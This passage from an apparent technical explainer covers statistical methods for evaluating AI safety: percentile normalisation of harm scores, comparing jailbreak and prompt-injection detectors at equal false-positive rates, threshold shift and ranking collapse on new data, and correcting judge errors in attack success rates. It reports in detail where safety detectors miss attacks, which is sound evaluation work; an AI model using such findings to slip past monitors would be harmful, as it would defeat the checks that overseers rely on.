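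Normalising within each model gives the two models identical sets of scores. Their mean is 0.60 rather than 0.50 because the pools are small and each score is included in its own percentile. With n distinct scores, the mean is 1/2 + 1/(2n), which is 0.60 for five answers and 0.505 for a hundred. A model with fewer answers therefore looks slightly more harmful, unless the evaluator uses mid-ranks. If a rule flags each model's top 20%, it catches A's answer that scored 0.30 but misses B's answer that scored 0.60.

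With A as the fixed reference, B's mean rank is 0.92, which is the chance that a random B score is higher than a random A score. No B score ties with an A score, so each B score's rank is the share of A's scores below it. B's five scores are higher than 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5 of A's five scores, which makes 23 of the 25 possible pairs. The mean is also the AUROC an evaluator would get by using the harm score to guess which model wrote an answer. The baseline is 0.50, which is A's mean rank against itself with mid-ranks. With B as the reference, A's mean rank would be 0.08, because the A score is higher in only two of the 25 pairs.

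A model's pooled mean is a weighted average of its mean rank against itself and its mean rank against the other model. The weights here are equal, so the pooled mean is (0.60 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.76 for B and (0.60 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.34 for A.

Each model's weight in a pool is its share of the outputs. If the evaluator sampled four times as many answers from B, with the same mix of scores, B's mean would fall to 0.66 and A's to 0.18, though neither model had changed.

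With three or more models, unequal sample sizes can even change the order. Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues (2018), in *Ranks and Pseudo-Ranks*, show this with three unusual dice. The first die beats the second with probability 7/12, the second beats the third with the same probability, and so does the third against the first. The table shows their mean ranks in a pool, with ties counting half:

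| Shares of the pool | First die | Second die | Third die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2/3, 1/12, 1/4 | 0.486 | 0.465 | 0.549 |
| 1/4, 2/3, 1/12 | 0.549 | 0.486 | 0.465 |

If the dice were harm scores from three models, the third model would look the most harmful in one evaluation and the least harmful in another. A larger sample wouldn't help if each model's share of the pool stayed the same. Brunner and colleagues recommend pseudo-ranks, which give each group equal weight in the pool however many items it contributes. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) proposed performance percentiles for comparing learning algorithms. This method also uses a weighted average of the competitors' distributions, so its results depend on which competitors are in the pool and how much weight each one gets.

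Adding a single item to a pool can also reverse a comparison. Rousseau compares two groups of ten papers by scoring each paper from 1 to 10, according to which tenth of a 99-paper pool its citation count falls in. Group A averages 5.5 and group B 5.4. After a paper with no citations is added to both groups and the pool, A averages 5.09 and B 5.82. B's average rises because the extra paper lowers every boundary between tenths by one citation, which moves nine of B's papers into a higher tenth. Rousseau describes the case as purely theoretical and avoids it by requiring that any added paper already be in the pool. The reversal depends on coarse classes, which safety grades often use too.

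### When to update a reference pool

Even a fixed pool eventually goes out of date. Intelligence test scores, for example, compare a person with a sample of the population. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* explains that performance rose over the decades, so old norms inflated scores by about three points per decade. New norms bring the average back to 100. A reader who saw only scores based on current norms would conclude that performance had never changed.

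Ranking each year's models against that year's pool would hide a general improvement in safety in the same way. To measure progress, a developer needs to score old and new models against the same pool. A current pool still shows how a model compares with its competitors. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, asks test developers to record when they collected their reference data, because a change in the population can make norms outdated. The same record would help readers interpret a safety percentile.

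### How severity disappears from the worst outputs

In the example, a fixed pool preserves the difference between A and B but removes information about how harmful B's worst answers are. B's scores of 0.36, 0.60 and 0.95 all become 1.0 because they are all higher than any of A's scores. If those three answers had scored 0.31, B's mean rank would still be 0.92, although its mean raw score would drop from 0.454 to 0.258.

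scikit-learn's *QuantileTransformer*, a widely used tool for percentile scaling, learns its scale from one set of data and maps any later value outside that data's range to the nearest bound, without warning. If an evaluator fits it to the harm scores of a safe model's outputs, a mildly harmful output and an extremely harmful one will get the same normalised score when both score above the safe model's maximum.

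Pooling A and B separates the three answers, but only by rank. They get 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the top one would still get 1.0 if its raw score were 0.61 instead of 0.95. Less information is lost when the pool contains many outputs at every level of severity. If a large pool has scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the percentile rank is the same as the raw score. Pools of ordinary model outputs rarely have this spread because most outputs are harmless, so few scores fall in the range that matters most for safety.

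Researchers who study children's weight have a similar problem, because very high body mass indexes (BMIs) fall within a narrow range of the reference population's percentiles. *Association of the Healthy, Hunger-Free Kids Act of 2010*, a study of children in low-income families, therefore measured how far each child's BMI was from the 95th percentile for their age and sex. It defined severe obesity as a BMI at least 20% above that percentile. A safety evaluator could likewise report how far each output's raw score exceeds a high percentile of a reference model's scores. If the cut-off is A's maximum of 0.30, B's top three answers exceed it by 0.06, 0.30 and 0.65.

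*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines benchmark results after rescaling each one between two reference scores, as the Open LLM Leaderboard does, but it avoids the ceiling by not clipping results outside that range. With A's minimum and maximum as the references, B's top three answers would score 1.21, 2.07 and 3.32. The scale depends on the references, so the report treats combined scores as directly comparable only when they use the same references.

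Evaluators can also combine relative and absolute measures. *HarmProfile* (2026) bases half of its harmfulness score on an absolute severity rating from 0 to 1, and half on how often a judge finds a model's output more harmful than its opponents'. The win rate alone would have the same problem as B's 0.92, since a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. With the absolute rating included, a rise in severity can change the total even if the win rate stays the same.

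Percentile normalisation removes the size of the differences between scores. This loss is serious if a few outputs cause most of the harm. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for measuring social harm, assumes that worst-case failures drive harm more than average behaviour does. An evaluator who agrees should look at the raw scores of the worst outputs, because their percentile ranks may all be close to 1 even when their raw scores differ widely.

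Two models can also have the same mean rank when their scores differ in spread, even if the pool covers the full range. Suppose a reference model's scores are normally distributed, and a second model's scores have the same average but twice the standard deviation. The second model's mean rank is 0.50, but about 20.5% of its outputs fall in the reference model's top 5%. The variance of the ranks would reveal the difference. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that when the reference distribution has the wrong spread, the mean stays at 1/2 but the variance moves away from 1/12.

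The full distribution of ranks is even more informative. *Measure of gap and inequalities in basic education students proficiencies* (2018) plots it for groups of students ranked against a reference population. The curve can show that a group is behind the reference in one part of the range and ahead in another, which an average would hide.

### Within-model z-scores and min-max scaling

When each model's scores are normalised separately, percentile ranks remove more information than z-scores or min-max scaling do. The table below shows which differences remain after each method.

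| Difference between models | Percentile ranks | z-scores | Min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's scores are all higher by a constant | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| One model's scores are a multiple of the other's | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| One model has a few scores far above the rest | Removed | Partly kept | Partly kept |
| Means of A and B after rescaling | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0 and 0 | 0.30 and 0.40 |

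Min-max scaling leaves a gap between the means of A and B, but this gap reflects where each model's typical scores lie between its own lowest and highest, not how harmful its answers are. Suppose the developer of A fixes its worst answer, lowering that score from 0.30 to 0.12. A's raw mean falls from 0.104 to 0.068, but its min-max mean rises from 0.30 to 0.48 because the other four answers are now closer to the maximum. A is safer than before, yet it looks worse than it did and worse than B, whose min-max mean is 0.40.

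The z-scores are misleading in a different way. A's worst answer has a z-score of 1.93, while B's worst answer, which is much more harmful, has 1.68. This happens because a z-score measures only how much an answer stands out from the same model's other answers.

If A's worst answer had scored 0.95 instead of 0.30, its percentile rank and min-max score would both still be 1, and its z-score would rise only from 1.93 to 1.99. The z-score barely changes because a score far from the others also increases the standard deviation. In a group of N scores, no z-score can exceed √(N − 1), which is 2 for five answers. All three rules therefore remove most or all of a threefold increase in the harm score of A's worst answer.

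The maximum possible z-score is much higher in large groups. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, compare this maximum with that of a percentile method, which takes each score's mid-rank and looks up the value at that percentile of a normal distribution. For eight scores, the maximum is 2.65 with z-scores and 1.53 with the percentile method. For 256 scores, the maximums are 15.97 and 2.89. Chen and colleagues also point out that z-scores match only the mean and variance of two sets of scores, while percentiles match the entire shape of their distributions.

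### The case for percentiles

This resistance to extreme values helps when the extremes are errors. In the example where A's worst answer scores 0.95, the min-max score of the answer at 0.10 falls from 0.29 to 0.09 and its z-score falls from −0.04 to −0.37, but its percentile rank stays at 0.80. A judge's mistake in the 0.95 would therefore not distort the percentile ranks of the other four answers. But if the answer really was that harmful, percentile normalisation removes the most important fact about the model, which is how harmful its worst answer was.

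Extreme values can distort min-max scaling and z-scores much more than they distort percentile scaling. In *Compare the effect of different scalers on data with outliers*, RV, Lemaitre and Unterthiner rescaled data on Californian housing in which a few areas averaged more than 1,200 people per household. Min-max scaling squeezed all the normal values between 0 and 0.005, and z-scores squeezed most of them between −0.2 and 0.2. Percentile scaling spread the normal values out evenly but made the extreme areas indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

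Percentiles also don't depend on the scale of the score. Converting A's scores to log-odds changes the z-score of the answer at 0.10 from −0.04 to 0.37, from just below average to above it. Its percentile rank is 0.80 on either scale. This helps evaluators compare instruments with arbitrary scales, and it is why genomics laboratories use quantile normalisation on measurements from different arrays. The LM-Polygraph documentation lists percentile ranks as one way to turn uncertainty measures with different ranges into scores between 0 and 1, with a warning that some detail may be lost.

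Percentiles taken within each group can even improve a pooled comparison if differences in score level between groups are meaningless. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) describes a score that separates positive items from negative ones perfectly within every group, but whose values depend mostly on the group. If there are ten such groups of equal size and half of each group is positive, the AUROC is 1 in every group but only 0.55 when the groups are pooled. Converting the scores to percentile ranks within each group raises the pooled AUROC to 1.

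They found a similar problem in real data, using 35 measures of a language model's uncertainty to predict which of its 11,019 answers to four sets of questions were wrong. In 66 comparisons on held-out data, one measure beat another within all four sets but lost when the sets were mixed in certain proportions. Ranking the scores within each set removed all 66 reversals. Once each measure has the same distribution in every set, one measure's pooled advantage over another is a sum of its advantages within the sets, with positive weights. A measure that wins in all four sets therefore can't lose overall.

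But Movahhedrad and colleagues warn that this step can discard useful information about which groups are riskier, as separate min-max scaling did for the all-harmful and all-benign chatbots. A smaller loss remains when both chatbots give both kinds of answer. Suppose a detector scores every harmful answer above every benign one, and that 10% of the first chatbot's answers and 60% of the second's are harmful. After ranking within each chatbot, a benign answer from the first can rank at 0.85 while a harmful one from the second ranks at only 0.45. If each chatbot contributes the same number of answers, the pooled AUROC falls from 1 to 0.86.

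## How can harm detectors with different score scales be compared?

Evaluators usually compare harm detectors that use different score scales by setting each detector's threshold so that all of them wrongly flag the same share of a set of benign messages. They then count how many harmful messages each detector catches. This removes differences of scale, but the choice of benign messages can determine which detector ranks first. A threshold set on one group of benign messages also often causes many more false alarms on others.

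### Setting thresholds for the same false-positive rate

The evaluator runs every detector on the same benign set. For a tolerated FPR of α, the evaluator sets each detector's threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of its own benign scores, so that a share α of them lies above it. The evaluator then runs the detectors on harmful messages and compares their TPRs. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), for example, uses the 0.99 quantile of benign scores as the threshold for each of three released prompt-injection detectors, to target an FPR of 1%.

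In the table below, detector R returns a probability, while detector S returns a difference between two log-likelihoods, which can be any number.

| | Detector R | Detector S |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of ten benign messages | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | −6, −5.5, −5, −4.5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 3 |
| Scores of five harmful messages | 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.90 | 0.2, 0.5, 2, 4, 6 |
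| 90% quantile of the benign scores | 0.20 | 1 |
| TPR at an FPR of 10% | 80% | 60% |
| Harmful messages' percentile ranks in the benign pool | 80%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 100% | 80%, 80%, 90%, 100%, 100% |

At the natural cut-offs, 0.5 for detector R and 0 for detector S, R catches one of the five harmful messages and S catches all five, though S also flags two benign messages. When both thresholds are set to give a false positive rate of 10%, R catches four harmful messages and S catches three.

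This method is percentile normalisation, with each detector's benign scores as its reference pool. At an FPR of α, a detector flags a message exactly when its percentile rank in that pool is at least 1 − α, provided its score doesn't tie with a benign score. The TPR at an FPR of 10% is therefore the share of harmful messages that rank at 90% or higher. Unlike ranking within each model's own outputs, this doesn't force every detector to have the same average rank, because the harmful messages aren't in the pool and a good detector can rank all of them near 100%.

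The average of the harmful messages' ranks is the AUROC, which is 0.90 for both R and S. Which detector is better still depends on α. R is better at an FPR of 10%, but at an FPR of 0%, S catches two harmful messages and R catches only one.

Medical researchers do much the same with blood tests. *Systematic Evaluation of Candidate Blood Markers for Detecting Ovarian Cancer* rescales each marker so that its values in healthy women have a mean of zero and a variance of one. This puts the markers in common units without changing their ROC curves. The paper then ranks the markers by sensitivity (the TPR) at high specificity (a low FPR). The rescaling uses only healthy women, but the ranking also counts surgical patients without cancer as negatives.

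The method fails when a detector gives many messages the same score. If 3% of benign messages get the top score of 1, every threshold either gives an FPR of at least 3% or flags nothing. This problem affects guards like the reasoning model whose scores were almost all zero or one.

### How the benign pool can decide the winner

Suppose ten harmless questions from real users replace the ten benign messages. S's benign scores stay the same, but R's become 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.28, 0.32, 0.50 and 0.60. R's threshold for an FPR of 10% rises from 0.20 to 0.50, so R catches only one harmful message, while S still catches three. At its old threshold, R would have flagged four of the ten new questions.

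A reversal of this kind occurred in experiments by Tehabsim and colleagues. They tested four jailbreak detectors that read the internal states of the language model they protect, and a simpler one, windowed perplexity, that measures how unusual a prompt's text is. They ran all five on four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and twelve types of attack. For each detector, they set one threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and another on real users' prompts from ToxicChat. Both thresholds targeted an FPR of 5%. The table shows the share of attacks caught on Llama-2, averaged over the twelve types.

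| Detector | FPR on real users, curated threshold | Attacks caught, curated threshold | Attacks caught, real-user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

MTK ranks first of the five detectors with the curated threshold and third with the real-user threshold. When it ranked first, it also had the highest FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues caution that their results aren't a ranking of detectors, because they had to adapt some of the detectors. But changing the benign pool alone reordered the results for the same detectors on the same attacks.

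MTK's FPR on real users ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four chat models, and the other detectors usually missed the target too. On WildChat, a second set of real users' prompts, curated thresholds gave FPRs above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model. With a threshold based on only 200 prompts, chance alone could plausibly raise the FPR to about 9%, but most of the FPRs on ToxicChat were higher than that. The small sample doesn't explain the gap, because when Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on an equally small sample from ToxicChat, its FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold.

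They trace part of the problem to how the detectors work. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of examples, and the linear probe learned from the same bank, which includes other Dolly prompts. Dolly prompts therefore get unusually low scores, and a threshold based on them is too low for prompts from other sources. Thresholds transferred better between the two sets of real users' prompts, though not perfectly.

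Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But at that threshold, MTK had a TPR of 0.2% for one type of attack on one chat model, despite an AUROC of 0.918. This can happen when attacks rank just below the threshold. If every attack of some type ranks at the 92nd percentile of the benign pool, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold at the 95th percentile catches none of them. Of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a chat model, 11 had at least one attack type with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a TPR below 20%. At an FPR of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although average AUROCs reached 0.962.

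The TPR can also change abruptly near the threshold. In one case it rose from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%. If two detectors' thresholds are both set for a 5% FPR, their actual FPRs could easily differ by that much, so a large gap in TPR may come from a small difference in FPR. The problem is worse at lower target FPRs, because a threshold set for a 1% FPR on 200 benign prompts depends on the two or three highest scores.

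### Does a threshold still work on new data?

A detector can fail on new data because its threshold is in the wrong place or because it no longer ranks harmful items above benign ones. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call the first problem threshold shift and the second ranking collapse. Changing the threshold fixes threshold shift but not ranking collapse.

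In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found mostly threshold shift. Their detector uses a language model's internal activations to judge whether a text breaks a rule. They collected eleven datasets on safety and regulatory compliance, and tested the detector on each one after fitting it to the others. Its average AUROC was 0.728 on datasets it was not fitted to, compared with 0.849 when they fitted it to the dataset they tested it on, so some of the ranking carried over. But a single threshold for all domains, meant to catch 95% of violations, gave FPRs of 77% to 94%, so they advise setting a new threshold for each domain.

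Even the ranking carried over only between related datasets. When they withheld a whole group of datasets, the AUROC on that group was about chance (0.55 for safety and 0.48 for compliance). A model that only counted words matched the 0.728 average, so the detector may have learned little beyond vocabulary on many of the datasets.

Recalibrating scores doesn't ensure that a threshold will give the same false positive rate (FPR) on new data. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven vision-language models to label content safe or unsafe, using 15 wordings of the question. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on the training data of one benchmark. The average FPR was 5.4% to 6.0% on that benchmark's test data and 16.2% to 17.4% on a second benchmark, depending on how they chose or combined the wordings. Two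 versions with scores recalibrated on the first benchmark had average FPRs of 17.4% and 19.5% on the second.

Unequal FPRs also make it hard to tell which method is better. On the second benchmark, averaging the scores from all 15 wordings caught 40.7% of unsafe items with an FPR of 17.4%, while the best single wording caught 35.6% with an FPR of 16.2%. When Weng and colleagues compared the two at equal FPRs, the average did better at 5% and 10% but worse at 1%.

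Benign data can differ even when the kind of task stays the same. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a public detector that flags an email assistant's reply if it resembles earlier emails too closely. Xiao set a threshold that gave no alerts on 192 legitimate replies. On 192 new legitimate replies, with the same four kinds of task but different request templates and source formats, the detector gave 15 false alerts for one assistant (an FPR of 7.8%) and 69 for another (35.9%). Raising the threshold also reduced the harmful replies it caught from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. Xiao changed the templates and formats together, so we can't tell which caused the false alerts.

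Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest case of ranking collapse. They moved simple detectors between two benchmarks of images paired with requests, keeping thresholds set for a 5% FPR. The FPR was between 1.7% and 13.6% in one direction and between 55.0% and 79.5% in the other. Resetting the thresholds using benign items from the new benchmark brought every FPR to between 4.2% and 5.1%, although Zhang and colleagues measured this on the same items they used to set the thresholds. The transferred detectors still caught only 6.4% to 14.4% of harmful items on average, compared with 34.4% to 88.9% for detectors trained on the new benchmark. The transferred detectors' AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.67, so no threshold could have helped much. An evaluator who checked only the FPR after the thresholds were reset would have thought these detectors worked.

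### Guards that rank well but have poor probabilities

The detector that ranks messages best can have less accurate probabilities than another detector. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the best average AUPRC, a measure of ranking, at 94.1 out of 100, while their own detector, LLaDA-Guard, had 92.7. But Qwen3Guard was less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 13.8% against LLaDA-Guard's 8.8%. This difference also affected decisions at the standard threshold of 0.5. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard had a higher AUPRC than LLaDA-Guard, 89.8 against 84.5, but a lower F1, 68.9 against 77.6. Qwen3Guard might do better with another threshold, but an operator would need labelled data to find it.

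*CorrectGuard* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that estimate whether a guard's decision is correct. On datasets unlike those used in training, the models still had high AUROCs, but even the best had a calibration error of 20.6%.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave several language models the same balanced set of harmful and benign items from seven benchmarks. At its default threshold, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo had the lowest calibration error but missed the most harmful items. An average calibration error can also hide large differences between harmful and benign items. Llama's error was 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones.

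Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides the log-odds of every score by one constant. With a constant of 3, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.79, a score of 0.02 becomes 0.21, and a score of 0.5 stays the same. No score crosses 0.5, so the decisions at that threshold don't change. Hu used temperature scaling to reduce the calibration error of six models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but Llama still flagged 85% of benign items. To change that rate, an operator has to move the threshold or shift all the scores in one direction.

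The best correction may depend on whether the guard is scoring prompts or responses. Liu and colleagues found that, under jailbreak attacks, temperature scaling helped more with responses, while contextual calibration helped more with prompts. Contextual calibration corrects for the label a model tends to give when its input has no real content.

### Comparing scores only within a request

Evaluators can avoid thresholds by checking whether a detector ranks harmful responses above harmless ones. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that makes this comparison separately for each harmful request. Each request has four harmful responses and eight harmless ones. Of the harmless responses, three are safe, such as a refusal, three are off-topic, and two are useless, such as one that promises help but gives none.

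For each request, the benchmark compares the detector's lowest score for a harmful response with its scores for the other responses. The detector gets half a point if this lowest harmful score is higher than its highest score for a safe response, and zero otherwise. If it gets the half point, it gets another half if the lowest harmful score is also higher than every score for an irrelevant or useless response, or a quarter if it ties with the highest of those scores. The final result is the average over all requests.

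Only the order of scores within a request counts, so the result is the same for a scale of 0 to 1 and a scale of 1 to 10. Labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" also work if the evaluator converts them to 0 and 1. The result wouldn't change even if the detector used a different scale for every request. For example, a detector might give harmful responses 0.3 and harmless ones 0.1 on one request, and 0.9 and 0.6 on another. It would get full marks, but no single threshold could separate the harmful responses from the harmless ones across both requests. A good result therefore doesn't show that the detector would work as a filter.

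The rule is also strict, because one bad score can lose a detector all the credit for a request. A detector that gives only yes-or-no labels gets no credit for a request if it misses any of the four harmful responses. If it caught each one independently with 95% probability, it would catch all four on only 81% of requests.

Yang and colleagues tested nearly 20 existing methods. The best was a version of ROUGE, a simple measure of how many words a response shares with a reference text. It scored 0.823 out of 1, while the best language model judge scored 0.750. This comparison favours ROUGE because the benchmark supplies a harmful reference answer for each request, which a filter in real use would not have.

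Google's ShieldGemma produced scores that seemed too low for a threshold of 0.5, but HarmMetric Eval, a scale-free test, also showed a weakness that scale can't explain. ShieldGemma ranked all the harmful responses above the refusal for every request. Its overall score was only 0.484, though, because it earned nearly all the credit for safe responses and almost none for irrelevant and useless ones.

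### When to test thresholds as shipped

Equal FPRs and shipped thresholds can lead to different choices. Sadhu and colleagues ran several guards on cases about regulatory compliance, first with their original thresholds and then with thresholds set using ten labelled pairs of examples:

| Detector | AUROC | F1, original threshold | F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.804 |
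| General language model as judge (8B) | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.817 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.715 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.580 |
| HarmBench classifier (7B) | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.656 |

Llama Guard 3 beats Qwen3Guard when both are used as shipped, but loses by a wide margin after both get new thresholds. The F1 scores in the third column are low partly because developers trained these guards to detect unsafe content rather than breaches of regulations. For choosing a guard, the last column is more relevant to a company that can label ten pairs of examples, and the third to one that will install a guard unchanged.

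Comparing detectors at an equal false positive rate (FPR) is fairer when the operator controls the threshold and has suitable benign traffic. It also suits researchers who want to know whether one detector picks up a better signal than another. The target FPR should come from the intended use because it can change the ranking, as it did for R and S between 10% and zero.

It is right to test detectors at their shipped thresholds when users can't or won't change them. A customer who receives only a verdict, for example, can't set a new threshold without the underlying score. Lek and colleagues give another reason for testing at 0.5, which is that operators often don't know in advance what share of their traffic is harmful and so can't choose the best threshold. An equal-FPR comparison would also hide some serious faults. Hu found that Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of benign items, but this wouldn't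 show in such a comparison because the evaluator would raise the model's threshold until it flagged only 5% of them.

Evaluators can cover much of both cases by setting thresholds on one benign set and keeping them fixed for a test on separate traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the FPR on realistic traffic, along with the TPR for each type of attack. If the FPRs differ between detectors, a second comparison at equal FPRs, like the one by Weng and colleagues, shows whether the detector that caught more was better. This comparison uses the test labels, so it doesn't measure what an operator would have achieved with the original thresholds.

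The evaluator should find these rates by counting flagged messages. Xiao discovered that DonkeyRail's public code instead estimated them by drawing a straight line between neighbouring points on the ROC curve. For one simple classifier, this gave an FPR of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, although only 23 of 1,500 benign messages (1.5%) scored at or above that threshold. The code gave a wrong FPR or TPR for all 21 published classifiers.

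## Can normalisation correct a judge that scores models unevenly?

Rescaling can correct a judge's uneven errors only if it uses human labels for each model's outputs. Within-model normalisation uses no labels, so it can't correct them. If the judge changes over time, rescoring the old outputs with the current version is more reliable than normalising each year's scores.

### When are two attack success rates comparable?

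Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a true success rate, the probability that an attack really gets a harmful answer. They argue that two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if the true rates are comparable and each ASR validly measures its true rate.

Correcting the judge doesn't make attack success rates comparable if, for example, one attack gets 392 tries and another gets one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had an attack success rate of 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries, but that study's baseline had only one. The judges weren't identical, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage over the baseline probably came from the extra tries.

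Measurement can fail before the judge sees an answer. The same earlier study reported ASRs above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of them, arguably for seven and clearly not for two.

### How judge errors change the ASR

Let α be a model's true success rate. The judge counts two groups of answers as successes: the harmful answers it catches, which make up TPR × α of the total, and the harmless answers it wrongly flags, which make up FPR × (1 − α). Therefore

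expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In the example from the first section, models C and D both comply with half of the harmful requests and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected ASRs are 0.46 for C and 0.60 for D. These figures determine the judge's error rates. When α is 0.5, the ASR is (TPR + FPR)/2 and the accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2. For C, TPR + FPR is 0.92 and TPR − FPR is 0.60, which gives the values below.

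| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

A judge's errors distort a comparison less when its error rates are the same for every model. The difference between two models' ASRs is then the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR), so any judge better than chance ranks the models correctly. The judges in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) together miss 16.4% of hazardous responses and flag 37.9% of safe ones. If these rates held for every model, true rates of 10% and 20% would produce ASRs of 42.5% and 47.0%. The gap would be less than half its true size, and a model that gave no hazardous responses would have an ASR of 37.9%.

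MLCommons grades each model against a fixed reference scored by the same judges. This is meant to cancel part of the error that the two scores share. MLCommons warns that the judges' errors may vary between models and attacks, in which case they won't fully cancel.

### Recovering the true rate

Solving the formula for α gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For C this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50, and for D it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard method from 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. The formula requires TPR and FPR to differ, because a judge that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often provides no information about α.

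The correction is a form of min-max scaling. Its lower bound is the FPR, which is the measured ASR of a model that never complies, and its upper bound is the TPR, which is the measured ASR of a model that always does. These bounds come from human labels, whereas ordinary min-max scaling takes them from the scores.

Within-model z-scores would also make C and D equal, but only because they give every model the same average.

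Rescaling cannot recover the true rate from the judge's verdicts alone, because C's ASR of 0.46 could also come from a true rate of 0.30 if the judge had a TPR of 0.88 and an FPR of 0.28.

### Do judges really err unevenly?

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study whose two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, also found that a judge's accuracy depends on which model it is judging. On direct requests, the accuracy of the HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge, ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a larger Gemma model. The audit labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so these figures don't show how accurate the classifier is on ordinary outputs.

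Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, provide the numbers needed to apply the formula. They ran GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a request, on two models with the same 520 requests. One of the researchers then labelled every answer. The HarmBench classifier did as follows:

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes according to the human labels | 22 (4.2%) | 26 (5.0%) |
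| Of these, caught by the classifier | 17 | 10 |
| False alarms | 6 | 0 |
| ASR according to the classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3, although the human labels show little difference. OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama-3 look more vulnerable, with attack success rates of 7.7% for Llama-3 and 3.5% for Llama-2. It flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that human labellers had marked harmless, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. After Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, the gap was statistically significant with OpenAI's tool but not with the HarmBench classifier.

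Some of these disagreements are about what counts as harm. Of the 16 Llama-3 successes that the HarmBench classifier missed, 14 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The classifier counts only unambiguous examples of the requested behaviour, while the human labels depend on whether fake news could plausibly cause harm. A correction based on human labels therefore depends on the annotator's definition of harm, and another annotator might have reached a different α.

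### Can one model's labels correct another's score?

Labelling is expensive, so an evaluator might label one model's answers and reuse the judge's error rates for the other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this by showing that the correction still works when the labelled and unlabelled answers contain different shares of successes, provided the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both sets.

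A judge that scores models unevenly does not meet that condition. If an evaluator applies C's error rates to D, the estimate for D is (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.73. The correction then widens the measured gap between C and D from 0.14 to 0.23, although the true gap is zero. In the data from Wan and colleagues, using Llama-2's error rates to correct Llama-3's ASR would lower it from 1.9% to 0.9%, further from the 5.0% that the human labels give.

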